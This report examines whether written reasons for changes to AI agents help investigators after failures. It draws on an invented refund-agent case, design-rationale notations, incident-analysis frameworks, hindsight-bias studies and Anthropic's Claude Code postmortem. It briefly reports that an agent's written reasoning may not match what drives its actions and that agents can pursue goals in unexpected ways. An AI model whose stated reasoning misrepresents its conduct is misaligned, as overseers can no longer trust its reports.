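# Recording why AI systems were changed, and whether it helps investigate their failures

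## What is recorded when an AI system is changed?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment service. The teams that run agents often replace the underlying model, reword the agent's instructions or adjust a numerical limit. Their software usually keeps a history of what they changed and when. Some teams also write down why they made a change: the need behind it, the effect they expected, the alternatives they rejected and the assumptions they made. Researchers call this the rationale of a change, and since the 1970s they have looked for good ways to record it in fields from architecture to software.

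No study appears to have measured whether written reasons for changes to an AI agent help people work out how it failed, though it seems natural to suppose they would. The evidence is indirect and comes from published investigations of AI failures, accident inquiries in other industries, and research on engineers who do or don't record their reasons.

### A refund agent and three changes

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model that makes decisions, tools that let it act on other systems, and instructions. The guide suggests refund approval in customer service as one use, because the work involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. The following example uses an invented agent of this ordinary kind.

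An online shop that sells lamps and furniture uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent can look up an order, pay a refund or pass the conversation to staff. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer gives the model in every session) includes the line "If a customer reports damage, ask for a photograph before paying." Separately, the shop's payment software prevents the agent from refunding more than $50 without staff approval. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI gives similar advice, and mentions large refunds as a decision that an agent should hand to a human.

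Three people make changes in March. On 3 March the support manager deletes the line about photographs, which is a prompt edit. On 10 March a payments engineer raises the limit from $50 to $200, which is a threshold change. On 17 March the engineer who looks after the agent replaces its model with a smaller, cheaper one, which is a model swap. OpenAI recommends trying such swaps once a team has measured how well the largest model does, but its guide also lists refund approval as a task that may need a more capable model.

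On 2 April a customer writes that a $180 lamp has arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and refunds the $180 within a minute. A week later the customer returns the lamp undamaged and asks for a second refund. The shop now knows that the first refund was wrong.

### Three kinds of record

The run log records what the agent received, produced and did. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is a draft standard for such logs, from a project that sets common formats for monitoring software. It has separate fields for the agent's version, the model the application requested and the model that answered. OpenTelemetry's wider list of fields includes the parameters of each tool call, which in this case would hold the order number and the sum of $180. The system prompt and the customer's messages are recorded only if the shop opts in, and OpenTelemetry warns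 that they may contain sensitive information. A shop that did not opt in could therefore have a log of the payment without the text that led to it. There is no field for the reason behind a setting.

If the shop did log everything, the investigator can see that the customer sent no photograph, that the agent didn't ask for one, and that the payment was under the limit. Nothing in the log looks like a malfunction, and the agent broke no instruction that it had on 2 April.

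The change record covers what the team changed in the system, when, and who changed it. Several products now keep one for agents. MLflow's *Manage Prompt Lifecycles* describes a registry in which nobody can modify a saved prompt version and users can compare two versions side by side. Users can attach a message when they save a version, but this is optional. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes a platform that issues a new version number whenever an update changes an agent's configuration. Its sample record includes the model, system prompt, tools, version number, and creation and update times, but has no dedicated field for a reason. *Cortex Agent versioning*, from the data platform company Snowflake, describes a comment field. Its sample comments are "Production release for Q1" and "Imported from feature branch", and an investigator could not learn from either why anything changed.

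From the shop's change record, the investigator learns that the photograph line was in the prompt until 3 March, that the limit was $50 until 10 March and that a different model was running until 17 March. The limit is part of the payment software, so its history may well be in another system, and the investigator has to know to look there. All three changes are possible causes. The model change is included because the old model may have kept asking for photographs after the instruction was removed.

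The third record is the rationale. Each of the three people could have written down their real reasons in a few sentences at the time. The support manager would have written that customers with $15 claims were giving up when the agent asked for a photograph, and that dropping the request carried little risk because staff looked at every claim over $50 anyway. The payments engineer would have written that staff were taking two days to approve refunds, that the spring sale would make this worse, and that false claims were unlikely because the agent always saw a photograph first. The engineer who swapped the model would have written that the new one cost a third as much and had handled 300 conversations from February just as well.

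Together, these notes show that nobody at the shop had decided that the agent should pay out $180 on a customer's word. The manager's reason depended on the $50 limit, so it was sound on 3 March but stopped being sound a week later. The engineer's reason depended on an instruction that the manager had already deleted, so it was wrong when it was written. The February conversations were a poor test of what the new model would do without photographs, because customers were still sending them at the time.

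The example makes the practice look more useful than it is, because all three authors were candid and two of them happened to mention what later went wrong. If the manager had written "shorten prompt" and the engineer "reduce queue", both would have recorded a reason, but the investigator would hardly be better off. The usefulness of a record therefore depends a good deal on which parts of the rationale people write down.

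### The parts of a rationale

Al Safwan and Servant, in *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (2019), interviewed 20 software developers about commits, the individual saved changes to a program's code. They asked each developer to split the rationale of a commit into parts, then to add to or remove from a list of nine parts drawn from earlier research. After merging near-duplicates, they had 15 parts. The list includes every part that at least one developer kept, so it shows what people may look for and does not set a minimum. Three of the 20 wanted to remove alternatives from the list, one of them because an alternative "is not something that you actually implement". Al Safwan and Servant do not expect anyone to fill in all 15 parts for every change.

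Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) adopted the list in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* for their work on Argus, a tool that uses a language model to recover reasons from project documents. They summarise it under four themes: the objective, design, execution and evaluation of a change. They exclude five parts that a version-control system already stores: who made the change, its time, its location, the modifications and their explanation. Most of these parts belong to the change record, in the terms used above.

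It is doubtful whether time should count as version-control data, because Al Safwan and Servant use it to ask why the developers made the change when they did. Their sample answer is a contract that fell due with the next release, which a timestamp would not show. The table therefore includes time along with the ten parts that Sun and colleagues did not count as version-control data, all filled in for the shop's new refund limit.

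| Part | What it answers | The change of 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the change achieve? | The agent settles most damage claims without staff. |
| Need | Why is that necessary? | Staff take two days to approve a refund. |
| Benefits | What good will it do? | Customers wait less, and staff have time for harder cases. |
| Constraints | What limited the choice? | The payment software allows only one limit for all products. |
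| Alternatives | What else was possible? | Keep $50 and hire more staff, or remove the limit. |
| Selected alternative | Why this one? | Hiring would take until May; with no limit, one false claim could cost thousands. |
| Dependency | Which other changes does it rely on? | None. |
| Time | Why now? | The spring sale starts on 14 March. |
| Validation | How does the change meet the goal? | Nine in ten of February's damage claims were under $200. |
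| Maturity stage | How finished is it? | On trial until the end of April. |
| Side effects | What else will it cause? | A false claim can cost $200 instead of $50. |

This account is far fuller than most engineers would write, but it still leaves out the photograph. The list has no part for assumptions, although Al Safwan and Servant note that earlier research on design includes them. The closest part is dependency, but that covers other *changes*, whereas the payments engineer saw the photograph line as how the agent worked. This gap is a problem for an investigator because the assumption is the part of the engineer's reasoning that turned out to be false.

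### Notations for design reasons

Research on design rationale is older than modern software version control. In *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) define design rationale as statements of reasoning that "explain, derive, and justify design decisions". They argue that a complete account is neither possible nor desirable, because designers make some decisions unconsciously and recording the rest would leave little time for designing. They credit the design theorist Horst Rittel as the first to call for systematic documentation of design rationale.

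Rittel's method, published with Werner Kunz in 1970, is called IBIS, short for issue-based information system. An *issue* is a question the designers debate. The proposed answers are *positions*, the points for and against each position are *arguments*, and the decision to accept one position and reject the others is the *resolution*. For the shop, the issue is how large a refund the agent may pay without approval. One position is $200. An argument for is that customers would no longer wait two days, and an argument against is that false claims would cost more. Organisations including the United Nations and the West German parliament tried IBIS in the 1970s, but none of the projects got past the pilot stage.

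Fischer and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to two omissions in IBIS. It cannot show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and it leaves out questions that nobody debates. Raymond McCall, one of the colleagues, had devised a variant called PHI (procedural hierarchy of issues) to fix both. PHI treats every design question as an issue, debated or not, and issue A *serves* issue B if the resolution of A influences the resolution of B. In the refund case, "Must the agent see a photograph?" serves "How much may it pay by itself?" An engineer who recorded that link on 10 March would have had reason to check the prompt. However, the engineer would first have had to notice the question about the photograph, and no notation guarantees that.

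QOC, which Allan MacLean and three colleagues published in 1991, stands for questions, options and criteria. AcaWiki's *Questions, Options, and Criteria* gives its purpose as making it easier to discuss the trade-offs behind a design. The designers pose a question, list the options that would answer it and assess each option against criteria that they state openly. The question for the shop is again how much the agent may refund without approval, and the payments engineer might have assessed the options like this:

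| Option | Customers wait less | Few false claims get paid | Staff approve fewer refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep $50 | against | for | against |
| Raise to $200 | for | for | for |
| Remove the limit | for | against | for |

The choice looks easy, but the middle cell is wrong. The engineer put "for" there because they believed the agent would have seen a photograph. QOC allows a justification for each assessment, but a table without justifications records only the engineer's conclusion, not the belief behind it. QOC also differs from IBIS in that it lays out the possible designs systematically and isn't meant to be a history of the discussion. The people writing it may add an option that nobody had thought of before the analysis began. That helps a designer, but an investigator should be careful about using the analysis to work out what the team considered on 10 March.

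Both notations ask for a fair amount of work. The architecture decision record, or ADR, is much lighter. The software developer Michael Nygard introduced it in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). An ADR is a text file of one or two pages about a single decision, kept with the code. It has a title, a context section that describes the circumstances in neutral terms, the decision, its status and its consequences, welcome or otherwise. The payments engineer's might read:

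> *ADR 14: Refund limit of $200 for the customer-service agent*
>
> *Context.* Staff take two days to approve refunds above $50, and the spring sale starts on 14 March. The agent asks for a photograph of the damage before it pays. The payment software allows only one limit for all products.
>
> *Decision.* We will let the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without staff approval.
>
> *Status.* Accepted.
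>
> *Consequences.* Nine in ten damage claims will need no approval. A false claim can cost us $200 instead of $50. We will review the total at the end of April.

The second sentence under "Context" makes a factual claim that is false, as anyone can discover in about a minute by comparing it with the change record. This check is possible partly because the ADR format covers the circumstances of a decision as well as the arguments. But an ADR without that sentence would also have satisfied the format.

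Nygard's rule for reversed decisions also helps investigators. If the shop goes back to $50, ADR 14 stays in the files with the status "superseded" and a reference to the ADR that replaced it. Someone looking into the refund of 2 April can still read the reasons that applied on that day.

Nygard had a different reader in mind, a developer who joins a project and is puzzled by a past decision. In Cognitect's article, he argues that without knowing the motive, the newcomer can only accept the decision blindly or change it blindly. The support manager's deletion on 3 March may have been a small case of blind change. The article's evidence is slight, consisting of a few months of use and six to ten developers who said they appreciated the context. Nygard also reserves ADRs for decisions that affect a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces and the like, and few people would count deleting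 a line of a prompt among them. *Architecture Decision Record*, a later article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, suggests considering short decision records in other contexts too. That seems right for agents, since one sentence in a prompt can determine whether an agent pays out the company's money.

### The investigator's question

The run log and the change record give the investigator of the lamp refund the order of events and the exact configuration on 2 April. The investigator can also use them to run experiments, restoring the photograph line or the old model and replaying the customer's message to see what the agent does. If the agent asks for a photograph only when the line is there, then the prompt edit made the difference, and the investigator can establish this without consulting any written reasons.

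The investigator cannot learn this way what the shop's staff intended. A second shop could have an identical log and change record and differ only in the reasons for its changes. Its manager and engineer might have agreed to accept an occasional false claim of up to $200 in return for quick refunds. The payment of 2 April would then be an expected cost, and the right response might be to do nothing. In the first shop the payment was an accident, and the shop should ask how two people came to change parts of one safeguard without knowing of each other.

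An investigator who already has the run log and the change record can usually rerun the agent and can often ask the people who made the changes. The written rationale should therefore be credited only with what these methods would miss or take much longer to find. It is presumably more valuable when those people have left or no longer remember their reasons.

Software developers say they look for reasons in situations like this. In *Developers’ Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant collected accounts from 46 developers, describing tasks that included debugging, reverting to an older version and analysing bugs after the event. In one account, tests failed when a project moved into production, and a developer who suspected a configuration change went through the commit to find out what each setting was for and why someone had introduced it. The shop's investigator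 is in a similar position. The accounts show that developers want the reasons when something has broken, but the study did not test whether having them leads to a better or faster answer.

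## What must an investigator find out after an AI agent fails?

An incident review is an organised inquiry into how a failure happened and what should change. Aviation has had standard categories for these reviews for decades, but they are new for AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a fairly complete set. It follows aviation in tracing a chain of causes, so that the review doesn't stop at the last mistake before the harm.

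### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are problems in how developers built the agent, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. They can arise from the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt or the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request, a tool that permits too much or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, made a bad choice or carried out its choice badly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

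The three kinds overlap, and one failure can involve all of them. The lamp refund does:

| Kind of cause | Candidate in the lamp refund | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The prompt no longer mentions photographs, and the model is new. | System documentation, change logs, the model's reasoning and actions |
| Contextual factor | The customer lied, and the payment tool allowed up to $200. | The customer's messages, details of the tool and its settings |
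| Cognitive error | The agent treated the customer's word as enough proof. | The model's reasoning, its replies and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include some of this information. Developers would keep the more sensitive parts, such as full logs, and hand them over if an investigator asked. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had already assessed such logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring as three ways for outsiders to learn how people use agents.

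The 2025 framework asks developers to keep a change log for each new model version, covering the data and methods behind the update and any changes to scaffolding or other components, so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the problem. Ezell and colleagues do not ask for the developer's reasons for making the update. They do suggest recording what the agent "was likely trying to achieve" with each tool call, but this would document the agent's purposes rather than the developer's.

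The omission may come from how they adapted the aviation model. The model they cite has four levels, and the highest covers the organisation and its processes. Their framework starts one level lower, with the organisation's design choices. An investigator can use it to identify the deleted photograph line as a cause, but the framework has no category for how the support manager came to delete that line.

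In September 2024, Anthropic changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt, adding an instruction about news from after the model's training data ended. Ezell and colleagues use this change as an example. They could quote and date the new wording because Anthropic publishes these prompts, but they had to guess the reason for it, writing that Anthropic "may have made this change because" the model's earlier replies confused users. Their guess is sensible, but an investigator would want stronger evidence.

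A smaller gap concerns the refund limit, a setting in the payment software, which the framework would probably count as a tool. Ezell and colleagues ask for a tool's version and the actions it allows, but they don't clearly ask for a history of its settings. A shop could follow their advice and still have no record of the change on 10 March.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a scheme for reporting incidents in which an attacker compromises an agent. The scheme draws on 23 experts from universities and industry and lists 17 elements that a report might contain, including the messages, the reasoning, everything the agent read or wrote, the tools it used and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task. The list does not include the reason for a change to the agent.

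The scheme records some information about intentions. It separates the autonomy and tools that the design allows from those the agent used during the incident. An investigator could use this to identify an agent that exceeded its permissions, but it would not flag the lamp refund, because the payment was within the agent's limit. The refund went wrong because the payments engineer held a false belief about the design, which the scheme has no place to record. Pustozerova and colleagues do recognise that every component can perform as expected while their interaction causes the harm, which fairly describes what happened at the shop.

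Kostakis Bouzoukas comes nearer to asking for reasons in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an article from March 2026. In a proof drill, a team picks one recent case that an AI system influenced and tries to rebuild it from records within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The resulting file has four parts:

- a timestamped account of the input, the output, the action and any human edits
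- the system in force at the time, including the model, its instructions, its main settings and the approvals for material changes
- the information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from
- who was responsible, what checks took place, and the rationale and approval for any material changes made *afterwards*

Because of where the word "rationale" appears, the shop would have to give reasons only for what it changed after the bad refund. Those reasons could help if the repair itself caused trouble in June. For the three changes in March, the shop would have to produce approvals, which might be no more than a name and a date. It made all three for ordinary business reasons, with no incident behind them. A team that makes such changes could pass the drill without recording why.

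### Four questions about the lamp refund

The shop's investigator has to find out what happened, what was running, what had changed and why. Rerunning the old configuration can substitute for written reasons in part of this work, but it helps much more with some questions than with others.

Only the run log can establish what happened on 2 April. A rerun shows what the agent tends to do, but it can't prove what the agent did that day, because a model can respond differently to the same message. The investigator also needs the customer's original words to rerun anything. Ezell and colleagues report, however, that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for no storage. If the shop had relied on a log with a 30-day limit and the customer had returned the lamp in mid-May, the conversation would have been gone.

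To find out what was running, the investigator combines the version details in the run log with the change record. Trying several configurations to see which of them pay the $180 is a poor substitute, because more than one probably would. A faithful rerun also requires the investigator to know the configuration already. Ezell and colleagues include among its requirements the same model version, the same runtime environment and the same settings, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies. An outside investigator may also need the developer's scaffolding code. The agent's tools must return what they returned in the original run. By the middle of April the order record shows a refund and a returned lamp, and an agent that saw this might well behave differently.

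The change record lists what had changed but not which change mattered, and here rerunning is at its best. The investigator connects the agent to a dummy payment tool and replays the customer's message under different combinations of the three changes. Removing one part of a system to measure its effect is called ablation. With three changes there are eight combinations, but the four with the old $50 limit need no test, since the payment software would have blocked a $180 refund every time. Suppose the investigator runs each of the other four 100 times and counts how often the agent asks for a photograph:

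| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph line in the prompt | 100 | 98 |
| Photograph line deleted | 60 | 5 |

In these invented figures, deleting the line was risky with either model. The model swap did almost no harm while the line was there, but a lot once it was gone. The investigator learns this without reading anyone's reasons for the changes, and more reliably than from a note, which contains only what its author expected to happen.

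Rerunning the agent is much less useful for finding out why people made the changes. The investigator could replay February's complaints without the photograph line and find that conversations became shorter, cost less and ended in a payment more often. The manager's reason might have been any of these effects or something else. When a change has several effects, they are only weak evidence of its purpose.

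Knowing why the line was removed is more useful for choosing the repair than for finding the cause. The shop already knows that restoring the line would fix the problem, but if it simply puts the line back, customers with $15 claims will start giving up again. Someone who knew the reason could have the agent ask for photographs only when a claim is above $50, which would deal with both problems.

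### Asking the people who made the change

If nobody wrote the reasons down, the investigator has to ask. Software companies usually do this in a meeting called a post-mortem. The online marketplace Etsy made one version of it well known. Its *Blameless problem solving* says that employees meet after a significant incident to build a timeline of events, draw out the lessons and recommend improvements. Engineers describe what they did, what effects they saw and what they think happened. The Quartz article *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* explains that they also give their expectations and assumptions. A good post-mortem therefore recovers much of what a written rationale would have contained, including the assumptions that Al Safwan and Servant's list leaves out.

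Investigators need people to be willing to talk, so Etsy's post-mortems are *blameless*, meaning that nobody is punished for giving a full account. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, John Allspaw, Etsy's former chief technology officer, argues that when a company punishes an engineer for an error, other engineers stop giving details, managers know less about how the work is done, and further errors become more likely. He argues from experience and gives no measurements. People are still accountable in a blameless post-mortem, and on his blog, Kitchen Soap, Allspaw describes the aim as a balance between safety and accountability.

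Much of this thinking comes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. An investigator should find out why a person's action made sense to them at the time, given what they knew, wanted and were paying attention to. Pointing out where people went wrong is easy for an investigator who knows how events ended, but it "does not explain much", Dekker writes in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), and may not prevent a repeat. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker traces the approach to Fitts and Jones, who studied pilots' errors in the 1940s, and argues that an investigation should start with human error rather than end there.

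Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* makes clear that the principle is a claim about perspective and does not mean that the decision was correct, though it is easy to mistake for a general excuse. At the shop, the payments engineer was wrong to think that the agent always saw a photograph. A reviewer who stops there will probably recommend that engineers be more careful. Following Dekker, the reviewer would go on to ask what the engineer could see on 10 March, and may discover problems the shop can do something about: the prompt was in a system that payments staff never opened, and nobody announced changes to it.

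Reviewers should hesitate before applying the same principle to the agent. The principle works for people partly because we know roughly how colleagues think. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents can pursue their goals in ways no human would have expected. Ezell and colleagues write that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions.

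To judge the engineer's decision by what the engineer knew on 10 March, the reviewer needs a reliable account of that knowledge. By the time of the review, both of them know about the lamp, and this affects what they think the engineer knew that day.

### Hindsight and memory

The classic evidence comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence gave each group a different outcome, so three of the four were misinformed.

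English-speaking students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An investigator who knows about the lamp will likewise find the deleted line about photographs very striking, although on 3 March it was one line among many.

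In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. The average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of others who hadn't known the outcome, which is close to what an incident reviewer does. Knowing the outcome still added 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. Warnings don't seem to help much. *I knew it all along* describes a later study by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted even though participants knew about it and were told to avoid it.

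Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a medium-sized effect with 890 participants, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the bias. The large successful study makes the effect hard to dismiss, but the two failures are a reason not to assume it is 10 points for every reviewer.

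People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao. After the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to give a higher figure than their original one. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

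The study supports keeping notes, because Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the errors only by comparing the students' memories with what they had written earlier. Suppose the shop interviews the payments engineer in late April. The engineer might honestly say, "We knew that a few false claims would get through." The reviewer could then conclude that the shop had accepted the risk and that nothing needs fixing. But the note of 10 March shows that the engineer thought false claims were unlikely, believing that the agent always saw a photograph. With the note, the refund looks like an accident again, and the reviewer has a specific belief to check.

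The participants were students recalling the probabilities they had given to distant events, not engineers recalling the reasons for their own work. Memories of reasons seem likely to drift in a similar way, since a person who now thinks an outcome was foreseeable will tend to remember having had some reason to foresee it. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it directly.

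Writing a forecast down did not seem to protect the students' memory of it, either. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecast before the visits what they would have predicted, and found essentially the same bias. An engineer who wrote a note about a decision in March may remember the decision no better in April than one who didn't, so the note helps only if someone reads it.

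### What a note leaves out

A note made at the time shows what its author was willing to write that day more reliably than memory does. But the author may have been wrong, as the payments engineer was about photographs. The author may also have given the reason most likely to win approval and left out another, or written defensively out of worry.

People probably most often leave out of a note what they took for granted, because they rarely write down an assumption they don't notice they are making. If the payments engineer had written only about the two-day queue and the spring sale, the investigator could not tell whether the engineer had relied on the photograph, had known that the line was gone, or had never thought about it. If a note doesn't mention something, that is very weak evidence that its author didn't consider it.

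Hindsight can also mislead the person reading the notes. Fischhoff's students judged the relevance of facts differently once they knew the outcome, even though they had the facts in writing. An investigator reading the March notes in April will go straight to the words about photographs and may wonder how anyone missed the danger. As a precaution, the investigator could show the notes first to a colleague who hasn't heard about the lamp, and ask what risks they see. Like the students who saw only the passage, the colleague wouldn't know the outcome. If they don't spot the problem either, the investigator has some reason to think that it was hard to see in March.

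Interviews are still worth holding when good notes exist, because the investigator can ask about what is missing. The support manager relied on the $50 limit in the note but did not say whether they knew that the payments team could raise it without telling anyone. The manager may be the only person who can answer that.

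## Did the reasons for changes matter in published AI investigations?

Companies seldom publish enough about a failed change for outsiders to see what helped the investigators. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed more than most, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code, its agent for writing software, was getting worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, each made to improve speed or reduce cost. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

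Anthropic gives a reason for each change, but it wrote this account after the investigation and does not say whether the investigators used reasons recorded at the time. The case can therefore show where knowing a reason would help, but not that a written record helped the investigators.

### The lower default effort

Claude Code has an effort setting that governs how long the model reasons. More reasoning generally improves the output, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks.

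Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup message and a new selector to make the setting easier to notice, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". The cause must have been easy to guess, since Anthropic had announced the change inside the product and its tests had predicted some loss. Anthropic seems to have spent most of the five weeks deciding that the loss was too large.

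Of the three changes, this is the only one with a surviving public reason from the day it was made. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, a copy of the release note, describes medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". It does not mention frozen screens. This is compatible with the April account, but an investigator with only the release note would not know which problem might return if the old default were restored.

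### The caching change

At each step of a Claude Code session, the model normally receives its earlier reasoning again, so it has the reasons for the edits it has already made. Anthropic caches recently sent text, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. If the user is away long enough, the text drops out of the cache and the next request has to process all of it again. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software would delete the old reasoning once, to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume, and then carry on as before.

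A bug made the software also delete the old reasoning at every later step, so each request kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task was lost. Users complained that Claude Code was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic also believes that the deletions repeatedly invalidated the cache, which would explain separate complaints about usage allowances running out too fast.

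Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made this harder. One was an internal-only experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. To explain this, the investigators needed to know what else was running on the machines they tested. They could have found that in a complete change record if it covered internal experiments, and the reasons for the experiments would have added nothing.

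The bug had already got past human and automated reviewers, several kinds of test and the staff's everyday use of the product. Anthropic describes long-idle sessions as a corner case, but they may be more common among customers. The software developer Willison (2026) had 11 open when writing and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in fresh ones.

Afterwards Anthropic reran its automated review tool on the faulty code with two models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the other code repositories involved, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one known bug, and Opus 4.7 wasn't released until 16 April, six days after the fix. The result suggests that the reviewers on 26 March lacked context, but the context Anthropic mentions is code. Anthropic doesn't say whether either model also received a description of the change's purpose.

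### The length limit

The third change was a prompt edit. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Anthropic addressed this through training, the way the product displayed reasoning, and the system prompt, where it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no harm, and released it with the new model on 16 April.

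The investigators found the problem by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than had been used before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The narrowness of the original tests had delayed the finding. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, so the 3% figure is only a rough guide to what users experienced. Anthropic also says that the line caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes.

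### Why the complaints were hard to read

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. At first it could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The dates help to explain why:

| Period in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort and the caching bug |
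| 7 to 9 April | The caching bug |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 20 April | The length limit |

Even within one period, users had different experiences. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle could have had neither problem in March and early April.

Outsiders could measure the decline from run logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ considers these findings a close match for the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

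The public change record would have been of limited help to someone like Laurenzo. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the effort change of 7 April for only some groups of customers and gives no reason for it. The entries for 26 March, 10 April and 16 April do not mention the deletion of old reasoning, the fix for that deletion or the length limit.

### Cause, intention and repair

Investigators do not seem to have needed a written reason for a change to find any of the three causes. They found them mostly by reproducing the bug and removing lines from the prompt. A written reason might have helped with the effort setting, because "slightly less intelligent" was an expected effect and matched what users were reporting. It could have hindered the investigation of the length limit. A candid note from 16 April would have recorded that weeks of testing had found no harm, and an investigator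 who trusted it would have looked elsewhere first.

Reasons were more useful for judging what Anthropic had intended. Software that deletes a model's reasoning at every step could be a mistake or a drastic way to save money, and the code alone may not show which. It was a bug because the team had meant the deletion to happen once. The lower effort setting worked as planned, but the plan was a mistake. Anthropic's investigators could presumably learn all this by asking colleagues, since the report was published only about four weeks after the caching change.

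Customers could not ask why Anthropic changed the caching, and some did not believe the official reason. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the change was meant to reduce delays, and in its fuller explanation it also mentioned the user's cost of resuming a session. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on the discussion site Hacker News that a user returning to a very long session could use a large share of their allowance on a single message. InfoQ reports that one commenter suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs and that "latency" was "a convenient excuse".

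The changelog contains a little evidence from the time. On the day of the caching change, Anthropic added a prompt encouraging people who return after 75 minutes or more to clear their session, with the stated aim of "reducing unnecessary token re-caching". On 4 April it added a notice telling some subscribers how much uncached text their next message would send. So the team was concerned about the cost of idle sessions that spring, much as Cherny said. But cheaper sessions benefit both the customer and the company, and neither entry shows whose costs mattered more. A frank note by the engineer who proposed the change might have settled the question.

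The reasons also mattered for the repairs. Anthropic wrote the length limit to deal with a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who compared the reason with the change could have seen this mismatch without running a test. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict changes made for one model to that model. It could also remove the limit knowing that training and the display of reasoning still addressed the original problem. The reason for changing the effort setting shows that restoring the old default might bring back the frozen screens. Anthropic restored it anyway, after users said they would rather have the intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

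Anthropic promises wider evaluations of every change to Claude Code's prompt, more ablations, gradual releases and tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It has also opened a social media account where it can explain product decisions to users. It does not mention asking staff to record why they make changes, for use in later investigations.

### The GPT-4o rollback

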